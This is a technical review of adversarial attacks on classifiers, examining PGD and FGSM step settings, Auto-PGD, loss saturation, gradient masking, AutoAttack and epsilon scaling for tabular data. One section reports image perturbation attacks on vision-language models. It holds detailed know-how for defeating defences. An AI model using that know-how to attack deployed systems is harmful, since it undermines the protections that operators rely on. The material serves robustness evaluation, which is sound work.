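Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, report a result that seems to contradict the case for multiple steps. They attacked two small neural networks, one that detects phishing websites and one that detects malicious network connections. They standardised each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so ε = 0.3 allows a change of up to 0.3 standard deviations. At that budget, FGSM reduced the phishing detector's accuracy from 0.91 to 0.30, whereas PGD reduced it only to about 0.72.

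PGD should not do this much worse than FGSM, because FGSM's end point lies inside the ball that PGD is meant to search. Rajhans and Khawarey's PGD took ten steps of 0.01 at every budget, so from the original record it could move each column by at most 0.1, while FGSM moved each column three times as far. They suggested instead that repeated projection makes PGD's changes more conservative. The budget and step size are the ones Mądry and colleagues used for MNIST, but Mądry and colleagues took forty steps.

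To compare attacks over a range of budgets, they introduced the Robustness Index (RI), the average accuracy under attack as the budget rises from 0 to a maximum:

RI = (1/ε_max) ∫ Acc(ε) dε, with the integral running from 0 to ε_max.

In practice they measure accuracy at ten evenly spaced budgets and join the points with straight lines. If accuracy is 0.9 with no attack, 0.7 at ε = 0.1 and 0.4 at ε = 0.2, the two segments average 0.8 and 0.55, and the index is their mean, 0.675. For a given model and range of budgets, a lower index means a stronger attack. Indices with different maximum budgets are not comparable, and two models' indices may differ partly because their accuracy without an attack differs.

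The index gives a rough check on how far PGD could move. If PGD starts at the original record and cannot move beyond 0.1, accuracy should stop falling once ε passes 0.1. If accuracy fell in a straight line from 0.91 to 0.72 at ε = 0.1 and then stayed flat, the index would be 0.75. If the same fall were spread evenly up to ε = 0.3, the index would be about 0.82. Rajhans and Khawarey report 0.76 in their text and 0.72 in a table, both closer to the value for the curve that flattens at 0.1.

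After reviewers questioned the result, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) returned to it in July in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, a paper mostly about tree-based models. They kept the ten steps and varied the step size. The table gives their results on UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of network connections labelled normal or malicious. The middle columns, calculated from the settings, show the largest distance the attack can travel and how many of the nine non-zero budgets lie within that distance.

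| Attack | Furthest travel | Budgets within reach | RI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, α = 0.005 | 0.05 | 1 of 9 | 0.776 |
| PGD, α = 0.01 | 0.10 | 3 of 9 | 0.761 |
| PGD, α = 0.02 | 0.20 | 6 of 9 | 0.724 |
| PGD, α = 0.05 | 0.50 | 9 of 9 | 0.679 |
| PGD, α = 0.10 | 1.00 | 9 of 9 | 0.674 |
| FGSM | ε | 9 of 9 | 0.713 |

PGD becomes more effective than FGSM once it can reach all nine budgets. At the smallest step size it does almost no harm, since its index of 0.776 is about the same as the network's unattacked accuracy, which the paper gives as 0.774 on a different sample. These are single runs, so the small gap between the last two PGD rows may be noise.

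The experiment supports the travel rule, but the paper's explanation does not. Rajhans and Khawarey write that at ε = 0.033 the ten steps of 0.01 overshoot the ball, so projection keeps the attack from reaching the boundary. Projection would put an overshooting coordinate on the boundary, and four steps in one direction are enough to get there. At ε = 0.30 they equate the ten steps with the full budget, although the steps add up to only 0.10. The attack could reach the boundary at the small budgets but not at the large ones, which is the reverse of their account.

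The arithmetic is the same for any kind of data, so an image attack with the same ε, α and T would have the same limit, although they describe the problem as specific to standardised tables. Standardisation matters only indirectly, because it encourages people to choose a larger ε than the 8/255 common for photographs, and a step size that worked for a smaller ε may then be too small.

### Why ε divided by T is too small

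Rajhans and Khawarey recommend setting α = ε/T separately for each budget. This is better than a fixed 0.01, but a coordinate that starts at its original value then reaches the edge only if all T steps have the same sign. If k of the steps go the other way, the coordinate ends at a distance of (T − 2k)·ε/T. With ten steps, one early step in the wrong direction leaves it a fifth of the budget short of the edge.

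In the worked example, a step size of ε/T is 0.25, and four steps lead through (0.25, −0.25), (0.5, 0) and (0.75, 0.25) to (1, 0.5). The u coordinate increases at every step and reaches its limit. The v coordinate decreases on the first step and returns to 0 on the second, so it gets only halfway to its limit, and J is 1.4 instead of the maximum of 1.8. With α = 2.5ε/T, or 0.625, four steps reach the maximum. A random start makes ε/T even less suitable, since a coordinate may have to cross the whole width of the ball.

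A May 2026 paper on the same network dataset also gives ε/T as the usual step size. However, *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (Nasir, Javed and colleagues, 2026) lists ten steps of 0.01 for ε = 0.3, a third of the step size that formula gives. Its attack starts at a random point. If the gradient's signs stay constant, a coordinate ends on average only about 0.09 from its original value in the direction that raises the loss, compared with 0.3 under FGSM.

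Their results show the likely effect. Figures are percentages of records classified correctly:

| Network | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 12.47 | 8.92 |
| Existing adversarial training | 27.00 | 28.70 |
| New method | 31.45 | 33.18 |

PGD did less damage than FGSM on both defended networks. It did more on the undefended one, perhaps because that network was so fragile that a small part of the budget was enough. With these settings, PGD gives a looser upper estimate of robustness than a single step does, although Nasir and colleagues call it one of the most powerful tests of robustness. Comparing the two attacks at each budget takes little compute, and if FGSM does more damage, the PGD settings should be rechecked.

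### Many peaks of similar height

An attack that can travel far enough may still miss a high loss, because a neural network's loss can have many local peaks inside the ball and a gradient method may stop at any of them. Earlier work therefore considered the maximisation intractable and used linear approximations such as FGSM instead. Mądry and colleagues examined the peaks directly in 2017.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested PGD on five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one for each dataset. PGD started from 100,000 random points in the l∞ ball around each image, and each run continued until the loss levelled off. For any given image and network, the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

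The runs appeared to end at many separate peaks with similar loss. Two peaks were typically about as far apart as two random points in the ball, and the angle between their perturbations was close to 90 degrees. Along the straight line from one peak to another, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much higher peaks than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD would withstand every such "first-order" attacker, making PGD a "universal" test. They compared this with cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can break it. They granted that isolated higher peaks might exist, but they had found none in 100,000 restarts. The first version of their paper called PGD the "optimal" first-order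 adversary, and the revised version changed "optimal" to "reliable".

The evidence supports less than the conjecture claims. All the runs used the same update on the same loss, so their agreement shows that PGD is consistent, but not that it comes close to the true maximum. If a model's gradients are misleading, every run could stop at the same low loss.

Similar losses do not make restarts pointless either. Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained MNIST network with different numbers of steps and starts, and measured the percentage of digits it still classified correctly:

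| Steps | One start | Twenty starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2 | 90.4 |
| 100 | 91.8 | 89.3 |

Accuracy under FGSM was 95.6%. An image counts as misclassified if any run succeeds, so small differences in the loss decide the outcome for images close to the decision boundary. Twenty starts of 40 steps each lowered accuracy more than a single run of 100 steps, but took eight times as many steps in total. On CIFAR-10, going from 7 steps to 20 lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%.

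### What later attacks did to the conjecture

In the 2017 version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues reported that the same MNIST network also resisted l2 attacks, with quite good accuracy even at ε = 4.5, a change large enough to confuse a person. The revised paper withdraws this claim. PGD had missed adversarial examples, probably because the network had learned to threshold its input pixels, which hides the gradient. An attack that uses only the network's output labels, not its gradients, showed that the network was much more fragile.

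The successful attack was not a first-order one, so strictly speaking it leaves the conjecture intact. But it does refute the broader hope that robustness to PGD would mean robustness to "all current approaches". If that had been true, developers could have tested a model with only one attack.

In 2020 Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers with AutoAttack, which combines two adaptive versions of PGD with two attacks of other kinds. Most of those papers had relied on PGD or a weaker attack. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure for all but two of the models, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them. Some of the published evaluations had used poor settings, so the limits of well-configured PGD don't explain all of these drops.

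A second experiment in the same paper separates the effect of the step rule from that of the loss. Across 43 models, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.00% under the adaptive version when both maximised the usual cross-entropy loss. When Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with a loss that compares the model's raw scores for different labels, the averages fell to 50.47% and 48.53%. With the same loss, a well-tuned PGD came fairly close to the adaptive version on average, roughly as the conjecture predicts. Changing the loss made a larger difference, which restarting PGD on cross-entropy could not have revealed.

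### A recent attack on vision-language models

Researchers still use the same loop on much larger models. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, December 2025) applies it to LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, two openly available models that take an image and a question and write an answer. The attack changed only the image, to raise the model's loss on the text. The test used 500 questions about photographs from the VQA v2 dataset.

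The step settings were adequate. They ranged from five steps of 0.5/255 for ε = 2/255 to thirty steps of 16/255 for ε = 255/255, so the attack could travel between 1.25 and 1.9 times the budget. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

| ε | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| no attack | 87.4 | 42.8 |
| 2/255 | 80.4 | 36.2 |
| 8/255 | 79.0 | 33.0 |
| 16/255 | 76.8 | 36.2 |
| 128/255 | 67.4 | 37.4 |
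| 255/255 | 51.4 | 31.4 |

Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama was less sensitive to larger perturbations, since its accuracy fell by about ten points at most while LLaVA's fell by 36. But Llama's accuracy rises from 33.0% to 37.4% as the budget grows from 8/255 to 128/255, and a complete search cannot do worse with a larger budget. The rise is about 22 questions out of 500, and part of it may be chance, but the attack clearly did not exploit the extra budget.

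Llama's baseline is also a problem because it is below the 75.2% that Meta, its developer, reports on the full dataset. Fox and colleagues attribute most of the gap to details of their set-up, such as the prompt format. At small budgets, Llama lost a larger share of its correct answers than LLaVA did (15% against 8% at ε = 2/255).

With ε above half the brightness range, an attacker can turn any photograph into a uniform grey rectangle, which allows a further check on attacks at the largest budgets. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. LLaVA's 67.4% at ε = 128/255 is more plausible, because a model can guess some answers from the question alone. Running the same questions with plain grey images would show how many. If an attack leaves accuracy above that level, it has missed a more damaging perturbation, the grey image,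 which can be made without a gradient.

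## Why the search can stall, and adaptive versions that correct it

An attack can miss an adversarial example inside the ball even when its steps are long enough to cross the whole ball. The cause can be the fixed step size, the loss, or a defence that leaves the attacker without a usable gradient.

### Cycles on the edge of the ball

With the loss 1 + 4t − 20t², a fixed-step attack got stuck alternating between two points on either side of a peak. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* reports that on image models such cycles form on the surface of the ball. Suppose the nearest adversarial example lies just outside the ball. Each step follows the gradient towards that example but overshoots sideways, and the projection puts the point back on the surface, first on one side of the example and then on the other.

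When the paper's program detects a repeated perturbation and ends the run, the model has already classified every point in the cycle correctly, so stopping early cannot change the result for that image. This argument does not hold for a model whose gradients vary at random.

The researchers tested the program on 12 defended models, with a step size of ε/4 and up to 1,000 steps per image. Robust accuracy was the same with and without early stopping on every model. The program saved between 42% and 92% of the steps on five ImageNet models, and between 46% and 96% on three CIFAR-10 models. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred labels, it saved more than 95% on two models and less than 2% on the other two. Nearly all the savings came from images on which the attack failed. Successful attacks typically needed only two or three steps.

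The attack can use the saved steps for new random starts, but on seven models these restarts lowered robust accuracy by at most a third of a percentage point.

### Momentum

Detecting a cycle saves time without bringing the search any closer to a peak. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, changed the update itself. Their attack keeps a running total of past gradients, g, and follows its sign:

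gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α·sign(gₜ₊₁).

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute slopes puts the gradients from different steps on the same scale. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total carries over, and μ = 1 keeps all of it.

Suppose one coordinate's share of the gradient alternates between +0.6 and −0.4. A plain sign step moves the coordinate up, then down by the same amount, so it makes no progress. With momentum μ = 1, the running total of these values goes 0.6, 0.2, 0.8, 0.4. The total stays positive, so the coordinate moves up at every step.

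Dong and colleagues tested this on ImageNet classifiers, with ten steps and a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale. The table shows how often images made to fool one network, Inception v3, fooled that network and a related one:

| Attack | Inception v3 (white-box) | Inception v4 (transfer) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% |
| Iterative, no momentum | 100.0% | 22.8% |
| Iterative, with momentum | 100.0% | 48.8% |

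Momentum made almost no difference in Dong and colleagues' white-box results, although they describe it as improving both white-box and transfer attacks. On all four source networks, the success rates of the iterative attacks with and without momentum were within 0.1 points of each other, because both already fooled the network on nearly every image. Momentum greatly improved transfer to other networks. Without it, taking more steps made the images less likely to fool other networks, apparently because the attack adapted to peculiarities of the source network. Images made with momentum against the averaged scores of three networks fooled a fourth 87.9% of the time.

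### Auto-PGD

Momentum still leaves the user to choose a step size. Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD so that the only setting left is the number of steps. It works as follows:

1. Set the step size η to 2ε and take one ordinary PGD step.
2. From then on, compute where an ordinary step would lead, z = Π(xₖ + η·sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y))), and move to xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + 0.75·(z − xₖ) + 0.25·(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)). The momentum weight of 0.75 applies to the new step, and the previous move gets the remaining 0.25.
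3. Store the point with the highest loss so far.
4. At each checkpoint, halve η if fewer than a fraction ρ = 0.75 of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if η did not change at the last checkpoint and the highest loss has not improved since then.
5. After halving η, return to the best point and continue from there.

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If η halves at every checkpoint, it ends at ε/128.

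The l∞ ball is 2ε wide, so an ordinary step of size 2ε moves every coordinate with a non-zero slope to one of its limits. The attack therefore starts by trying widely separated points and later refines the best one.

In the cycle on the loss 1 + 4t − 20t², only half of the steps raised the loss, so the first condition would halve the step of 0.15. If we ignore momentum, a step of 0.075 from the best point reaches a loss of 1.1875, and a second halving reaches 1.1969, close to the peak of 1.2. The second condition catches cycles that the first can miss. For example, a run might raise the loss on three steps out of four and lose the whole gain on the fourth, which exactly meets the 75% threshold but never improves on the best point.

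Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 models. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best fixed-step version on 32 models. Most of the other models had masked gradients. CAPGD, an attack on tabular models, uses Auto-PGD's step rule.

*Stop Walking in Circles!* disputes this advantage. It reports that on Carmon and colleagues' 2019 CIFAR-10 model, Auto-PGD left 69.4% of images correctly classified after five starts of 100 steps, while fixed-step PGD left 62.0%. But Croce and Hein got 61.7% on the same model at the same ε with a single 100-step run of Auto-PGD. Four more starts should not make the attack eight points weaker, so the 69.4% figure probably comes from a faulty set-up. The two methods seem about equally strong on this model.

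### When the model is too confident

Changing the step cannot help if the computed gradient is zero. Write z for the model's raw scores, p for the probabilities it computes from them, and y for the correct label. The gradient of cross-entropy is then

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y)·∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ·∇ₓzᵢ, with the sum over the wrong labels.

The first term shows how to lower the correct score and the rest how to raise the wrong ones. When the model is nearly certain of the correct label, all the multipliers are close to zero. With two labels whose scores differ by d, both multipliers equal 1/(1 + eᵈ). The last two columns show what remains of them in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic:

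| Score gap d | Exact multiplier | Stored, correct label | Stored, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 110 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0 | 0 |

A tiny gradient still works, because the sign step ignores the size of the slopes, but rounding can stall the attack. When the correct label's score leads the others by 20, the computer stores the correct label's probability as exactly 1, and the gradient contains no information about how to lower that label's score. At a lead of 110, the other labels' probabilities are also too small to store, so every slope is zero and the attack does not move.

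Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 model that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. Its accuracy was 81.3% with no attack, and Auto-PGD on cross-entropy lowered this only to 79.7%. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Croce and Hein then divided all the model's scores by 10, 100 or 1,000, which leaves every predicted label unchanged, and ordinary PGD gave a much better estimate of the model's accuracy under attack. In the table above, dividing the scores by 10 reduces a gap of 110 to 11 and raises the multiplier to 0.000017.

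A more general remedy is to use a loss based on the raw scores, called logits. The CW loss, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, is the highest wrong score minus the correct score. It is positive exactly when the model is wrong, and its gradient does not fade as confidence grows. Its value still depends on the scale of the scores, so Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which divides the same gap by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 12, 9 and 2, with the first label correct, the CW loss is −3 and the DLR loss is −3/10 = −0.3. Multiplying all the scores by 10 changes the CW loss to −30 but leaves the DLR loss at −0.3.

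The two losses did about equally well on average over the 43 models, but on individual models CW left robust accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR, and never more than five points lower. The DLR formula needs a third score, so it does not work for a detector with only two labels, such as normal and malicious. An attacker can use the plain gap between the two scores instead.

*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes another fix, a loss called MIFPE. It divides the scores by the gap between the top two before computing cross-entropy, and treats the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient. The top two scores are then always 1 apart, so the multipliers cannot vanish.

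Cross-entropy has another problem besides rounding. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) compared losses in Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. Against one ImageNet network, the attack succeeded on 85.0% of images with cross-entropy and 98.7% with a gap loss. The paper attributes the difference to the gap loss tracking the strongest wrong label at every step.

### Gradient masking

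*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at one leading conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, which hides the useful direction from an attack. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, without exceeding the budgets the defenders had set.

Thermometer encoding can stall the search because it replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-level scale, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in the pixel usually leaves the code the same, so the slope is zero except at the jumps. Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding in the forward pass but used the slope of a smooth ramp in the backward pass, a technique they call backward pass differentiable approximation. It reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80% to 30%, below the 47% for adversarial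 training without any encoding. If a defence only cleans up the image a little, for instance by compressing it, the attacker can treat the output as equal to the input in the backward pass.

A defence can also hide the direction by adding randomness. One defence switched off neurons at random, so each gradient was correct only for that draw. Averaging ten gradients before each step, a technique called expectation over transformation, reduced its accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031. Another defence resized and padded the image at random. Its designers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced accuracy to zero.

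Some defences run a long internal calculation before they classify the image, and the gradient shrinks or explodes as it passes back through it. PixelDefend, which first moves an image towards more typical ones, had a reported accuracy of 46%. An attack that used an approximate backward pass reduced this to 9%.

### AutoAttack

An evaluator usually doesn't know in advance which of these problems a new model has. AutoAttack therefore runs four different attacks and counts an image as robust only if it survives all of them:

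- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, one run of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD on a targeted form of the DLR loss, one run for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels.
- FAB, a gradient attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, also with nine target labels.
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

The table shows the percentage of images that each of four CIFAR-10 models still classifies correctly under each attack, at ε of about 8/255. The models are labeled with the names of the researchers who published them.

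| Model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, 2018 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Atzmon, 2019 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Xiao, 2020 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| Pang, 2020 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |

On the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, the three gradient attacks give results within half a point of each other. On each of the other models, at least one attack fails badly, though which one varies. The gradient-free attack was the strongest on the model of Xiao and colleagues, which is a typical sign of gradient masking. Across all 49 deterministic models in the study, Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss was never more than 12 points behind the best attack, but with cross-entropy it was up to 89 points behind.

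AutoAttack remains the usual choice. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of defended image models. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) used it to rank 71 defended models for CIFAR-10 and 21 for ImageNet. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and mix of attacks.

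But fixed settings also make it possible to fit a defence to the test, by design or by accident. Yu and colleagues studied a defence that adds a dummy partner for every real label. Training steers attacked images of cats towards "dummy cat", and the model outputs "cat" whenever "dummy cat" scores highest. Suppose the scores are 3 for cat, 8 for dummy cat and 5 for dog. AutoAttack's loss counts the attack as a success because cat no longer has the highest score, but the model still outputs "cat". A real error requires dog to score higher than both cat labels. When Yu and colleagues lowered the scores of the real label and its dummy together, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 29.5%, from the 58.6% measured with AutoAttack.

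Researchers have found weaknesses in more conventional defences too. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites an attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It also cites work showing that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) places probes in the training process and reports systematic weaknesses that standard evaluation had missed.

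### A defence that fell when others repeated the evaluation

"Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, seemed to need no adversarial training. It gives a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and uses several of the network's layers to score the labels. The CrossMax operation rescales these scores and keeps the third-highest for each label. The defence kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. An unlimited attack towards the label "cat" also produced cat-like features, which looked like evidence of useful gradients.

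In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) plotted the loss around an image and found it full of spikes. To test the original attack, they then rebuilt the model's last layer so that every input was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one for only 60% of inputs.

Their own attack was PGD with a series of repairs. They tested it on 100 images from each dataset, and the figures vary by about two points between runs:

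| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built on a copy that averages the scores instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients also averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a gap loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing CrossMax, which had been masking the gradient, gave the biggest single improvement on both datasets, except for the switch to long PGD runs on CIFAR-100. All these techniques already existed, so Zhang and colleagues mainly blame careless evaluation rather than a shortage of attack methods.

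Their first version had a serious error. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured its budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so perturbations grew to as much as ten times the limit. Fort found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected attack. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished images and check them against the original data with a separate program.

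### What the path of an attack reveals

A PGD run also leaves a record of how the loss and gradient changed along the way. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, examined whether this record can show how robust a model is. The study trained three copies of a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing, and attacked them with 20 steps of 0.25ε. This allows a total travel of five times the budget. Robust accuracy, with three random starts, was as follows:

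| Training | No attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Durgule then recorded single runs on 3,000 correctly classified images per model. The two adversarially trained models had nearly the same loss curves, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that models with similar curves can differ by 60 points in robust accuracy. However, the curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two models differ by only 2.3 points, and the 60-point gap appears at ε = 0.2. The comparison does show that a loss curve recorded at one ε may not predict a collapse in robust accuracy at a larger ε.

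The result for gradient direction is more convincing. Durgule measured the cosine similarity between successive gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. At the first step, it averaged 0.76 for the model trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at ε = 0.2. The two models were about equally robust to that attack, so a model can be robust without a steady gradient.

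The three models differed most clearly in the number of steps before the first error. The ordinary network usually failed after one step, while the model trained at ε = 0.2 classified many images correctly through all 20 steps. This measure partly overlaps with robust accuracy, since an image that is never misclassified during the attack counts as robust. The study covers only one small architecture and one dataset.

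### Checks on the attack itself

Carlini and colleagues and Athalye and colleagues recommend several simple comparisons that can expose a weak attack:

| What should happen | Why |
|---|---|
| More steps never raise robust accuracy, and doubling them eventually stops lowering it | An attack that keeps its best point loses nothing by continuing. If doubling still produces new errors, the first run was too short. |
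| PGD does at least as much damage as FGSM | FGSM's end point lies inside the ball that PGD searches. |
| Accuracy falls to chance or below as ε grows | At half the pixel range the attacker can reach the uniform grey image, and at the full range any other image. |
| White-box attacks beat black-box attacks | An attacker who has the weights can also run any black-box attack. |
| Random noise does far less damage than PGD | Noise ignores the slopes. |
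| The attack succeeds when the evaluator fixes a defence's random choices | If it still fails, randomness is not what is stopping it. |

The first check applies to white-box attacks. Transfer attacks became weaker with extra steps when Dong and colleagues ran them without momentum. Carlini and colleagues write that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but they also cite a case that needed a million steps. For random noise, they suggest trying at least 10,000 samples per image. If random noise finds even one adversarial example on an image where PGD failed, the gradient attack needs improvement.

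The black-box comparison could have revealed the problem with thermometer encoding from the start. Images made on a different model had reduced its accuracy to 67%, while its designers' white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. The large-budget check revealed a problem in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacks models that read voters' marks. With ε equal to the full brightness range, a momentum attack on cross-entropy still left one network with 16% accuracy. The researchers had expected zero, so they took this as a sign of masking and looked for a better loss for Auto-PGD.

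Carlini and colleagues also advise comparing attacks image by image. If one attack succeeds only on the first half of the test images and another only on the second half, the model keeps 50% accuracy against each attack but 0% against an attacker who tries both. Faulty code can cause the same symptoms as a masked gradient. *AttackBench* (2024), which compares gradient attacks under the same query limit, found implementation problems that kept many of them from finding better solutions or from running at all.

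A model can pass all these checks and still be fragile. Carlini and colleagues warn that there are probably completely ineffective defences that satisfy their whole list. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object to treating the five warning signs from Athalye and colleagues as a conclusive test, because some defences mask their gradients without showing those signs.

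## Choosing epsilon when columns have different units

A budget of 8/255 means the same for every pixel, but a loan application with an age of 41, an income of €52,000 and a 0 for "owns home" has no common scale. With ε = 1 on the raw numbers, an attacker can change the age by one year, the income by one euro and home ownership from no to yes. An ε of 5,000 allows a moderate change in income but also lets the attacker set any age. Researchers therefore rescale the columns first, and the scale they choose determines how much an attacker can change each column.

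### Common rescalings

Min-max scaling subtracts a column's smallest observed value and divides by its range, so ε becomes a fraction of the range. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) uses this scaling to compare five gradient attacks on eleven datasets, with ε from 0.01 to 1. At ε = 1, the ball around any row contains every other row within the observed ranges, including rows from the other class.

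Standardising divides by the standard deviation instead, as Rajhans and Khawarey did. The two scales are easy to confuse. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) standardise their columns but describe ε = 0.01 as 1% of the normalised range. A column's standard deviation is never more than half its range, so 0.01 standard deviations is at most 0.5% of the range. If byte counts run from 0 to 2 million with a standard deviation of 20,000, then 0.01 standard deviations is 200 bytes, or 0.01% of the range.

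Both scales also depend on which rows the researcher collected. Suppose the byte counts of 10,000 flows have a standard deviation of 20,000. Adding one flow of 10 million bytes raises the standard deviation to about 102,000, so a budget of 0.3 standard deviations grows from 6,000 bytes to about 30,600 for every flow in the table.

Yes/no columns fit neither scale well. A column of zeros and ones has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so an attack with a budget of 0.3 standard deviations can change a value by at most 0.15. Flipping a value takes at least two standard deviations, or about ten if only 1% of rows have a one. Rajhans and Khawarey describe the columns of their phishing dataset as having two or three possible values. Their attack cannot reach another valid value in these columns, so their phishing scores partly measure how the network responds to fractional values that no web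 page could produce.

Categorical columns cause the same trouble. One-hot encoding gives each category its own 0/1 column, and in the census dataset that He and colleagues use, eight categorical columns become 99 of the model's 105 inputs. At ε = 0.3, a sign step can change a record from married to 0.7 married and 0.3 divorced. Numbering the categories is no better, because the distances between them are then arbitrary. If TCP is 0, UDP is 1 and ICMP is 2, the attacker needs twice the ε to change TCP to ICMP as to change it to UDP.

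### What rescaling does to the ball and the step

Write sᵢ for the scale of column i, such as its standard deviation or its range. An l∞ budget on the scaled values allows a raw change of up to

εᵢ = ε·sᵢ

in each column, so the cube becomes a box with unequal sides. The l2 condition becomes Σ(δᵢ/sᵢ)² ≤ ε², which describes an ellipsoid that extends ε·sᵢ along each axis.

The step size must also be scaled to each column. If ages have a standard deviation of 12 years and incomes one of €30,000, ε = 0.1 gives limits of 1.2 years and €3,000. A scaled step of α = 0.025 moves the age by 0.3 years and the income by €750, so both can reach their limits in four steps. With a raw step of 0.3 for both columns, the income would need 10,000 steps to reach its limit. With a raw step of 750, the age would jump to one of its limits every time. The raw update for the l∞ attack should therefore be α·sᵢ·sign(gᵢ),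 where sᵢ is the column's scale (here its standard deviation) and gᵢ is the slope of the loss per raw unit.

An l2 attack uses the size of the slopes as well as their signs, so each column's scale affects the step twice. Suppose the loss rises by 0.05 per year of age and by 0.00001 per euro of income. In raw units, the slope for age is 5,000 times the slope for income. If the standard deviations are 12 years and 30,000 euros, the slopes per standard deviation are 0.6 and 0.3, so the slope for age is only twice as large. Converting the step back to raw units multiplies it by the standard deviation sᵢ again, which makes the raw step proportional to sᵢ²·gᵢ, where gᵢ is the raw slope.

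Projecting onto the box still means clipping each column, and the result is the same in raw or scaled units. For the ellipsoid, the nearest point depends on the units used to measure distance, and in raw units it has no simple formula. It is easiest to run the whole attack on the scaled values, where the ellipsoid is a sphere again, and convert the finished row back to raw units.

### Converting a budget back to raw values

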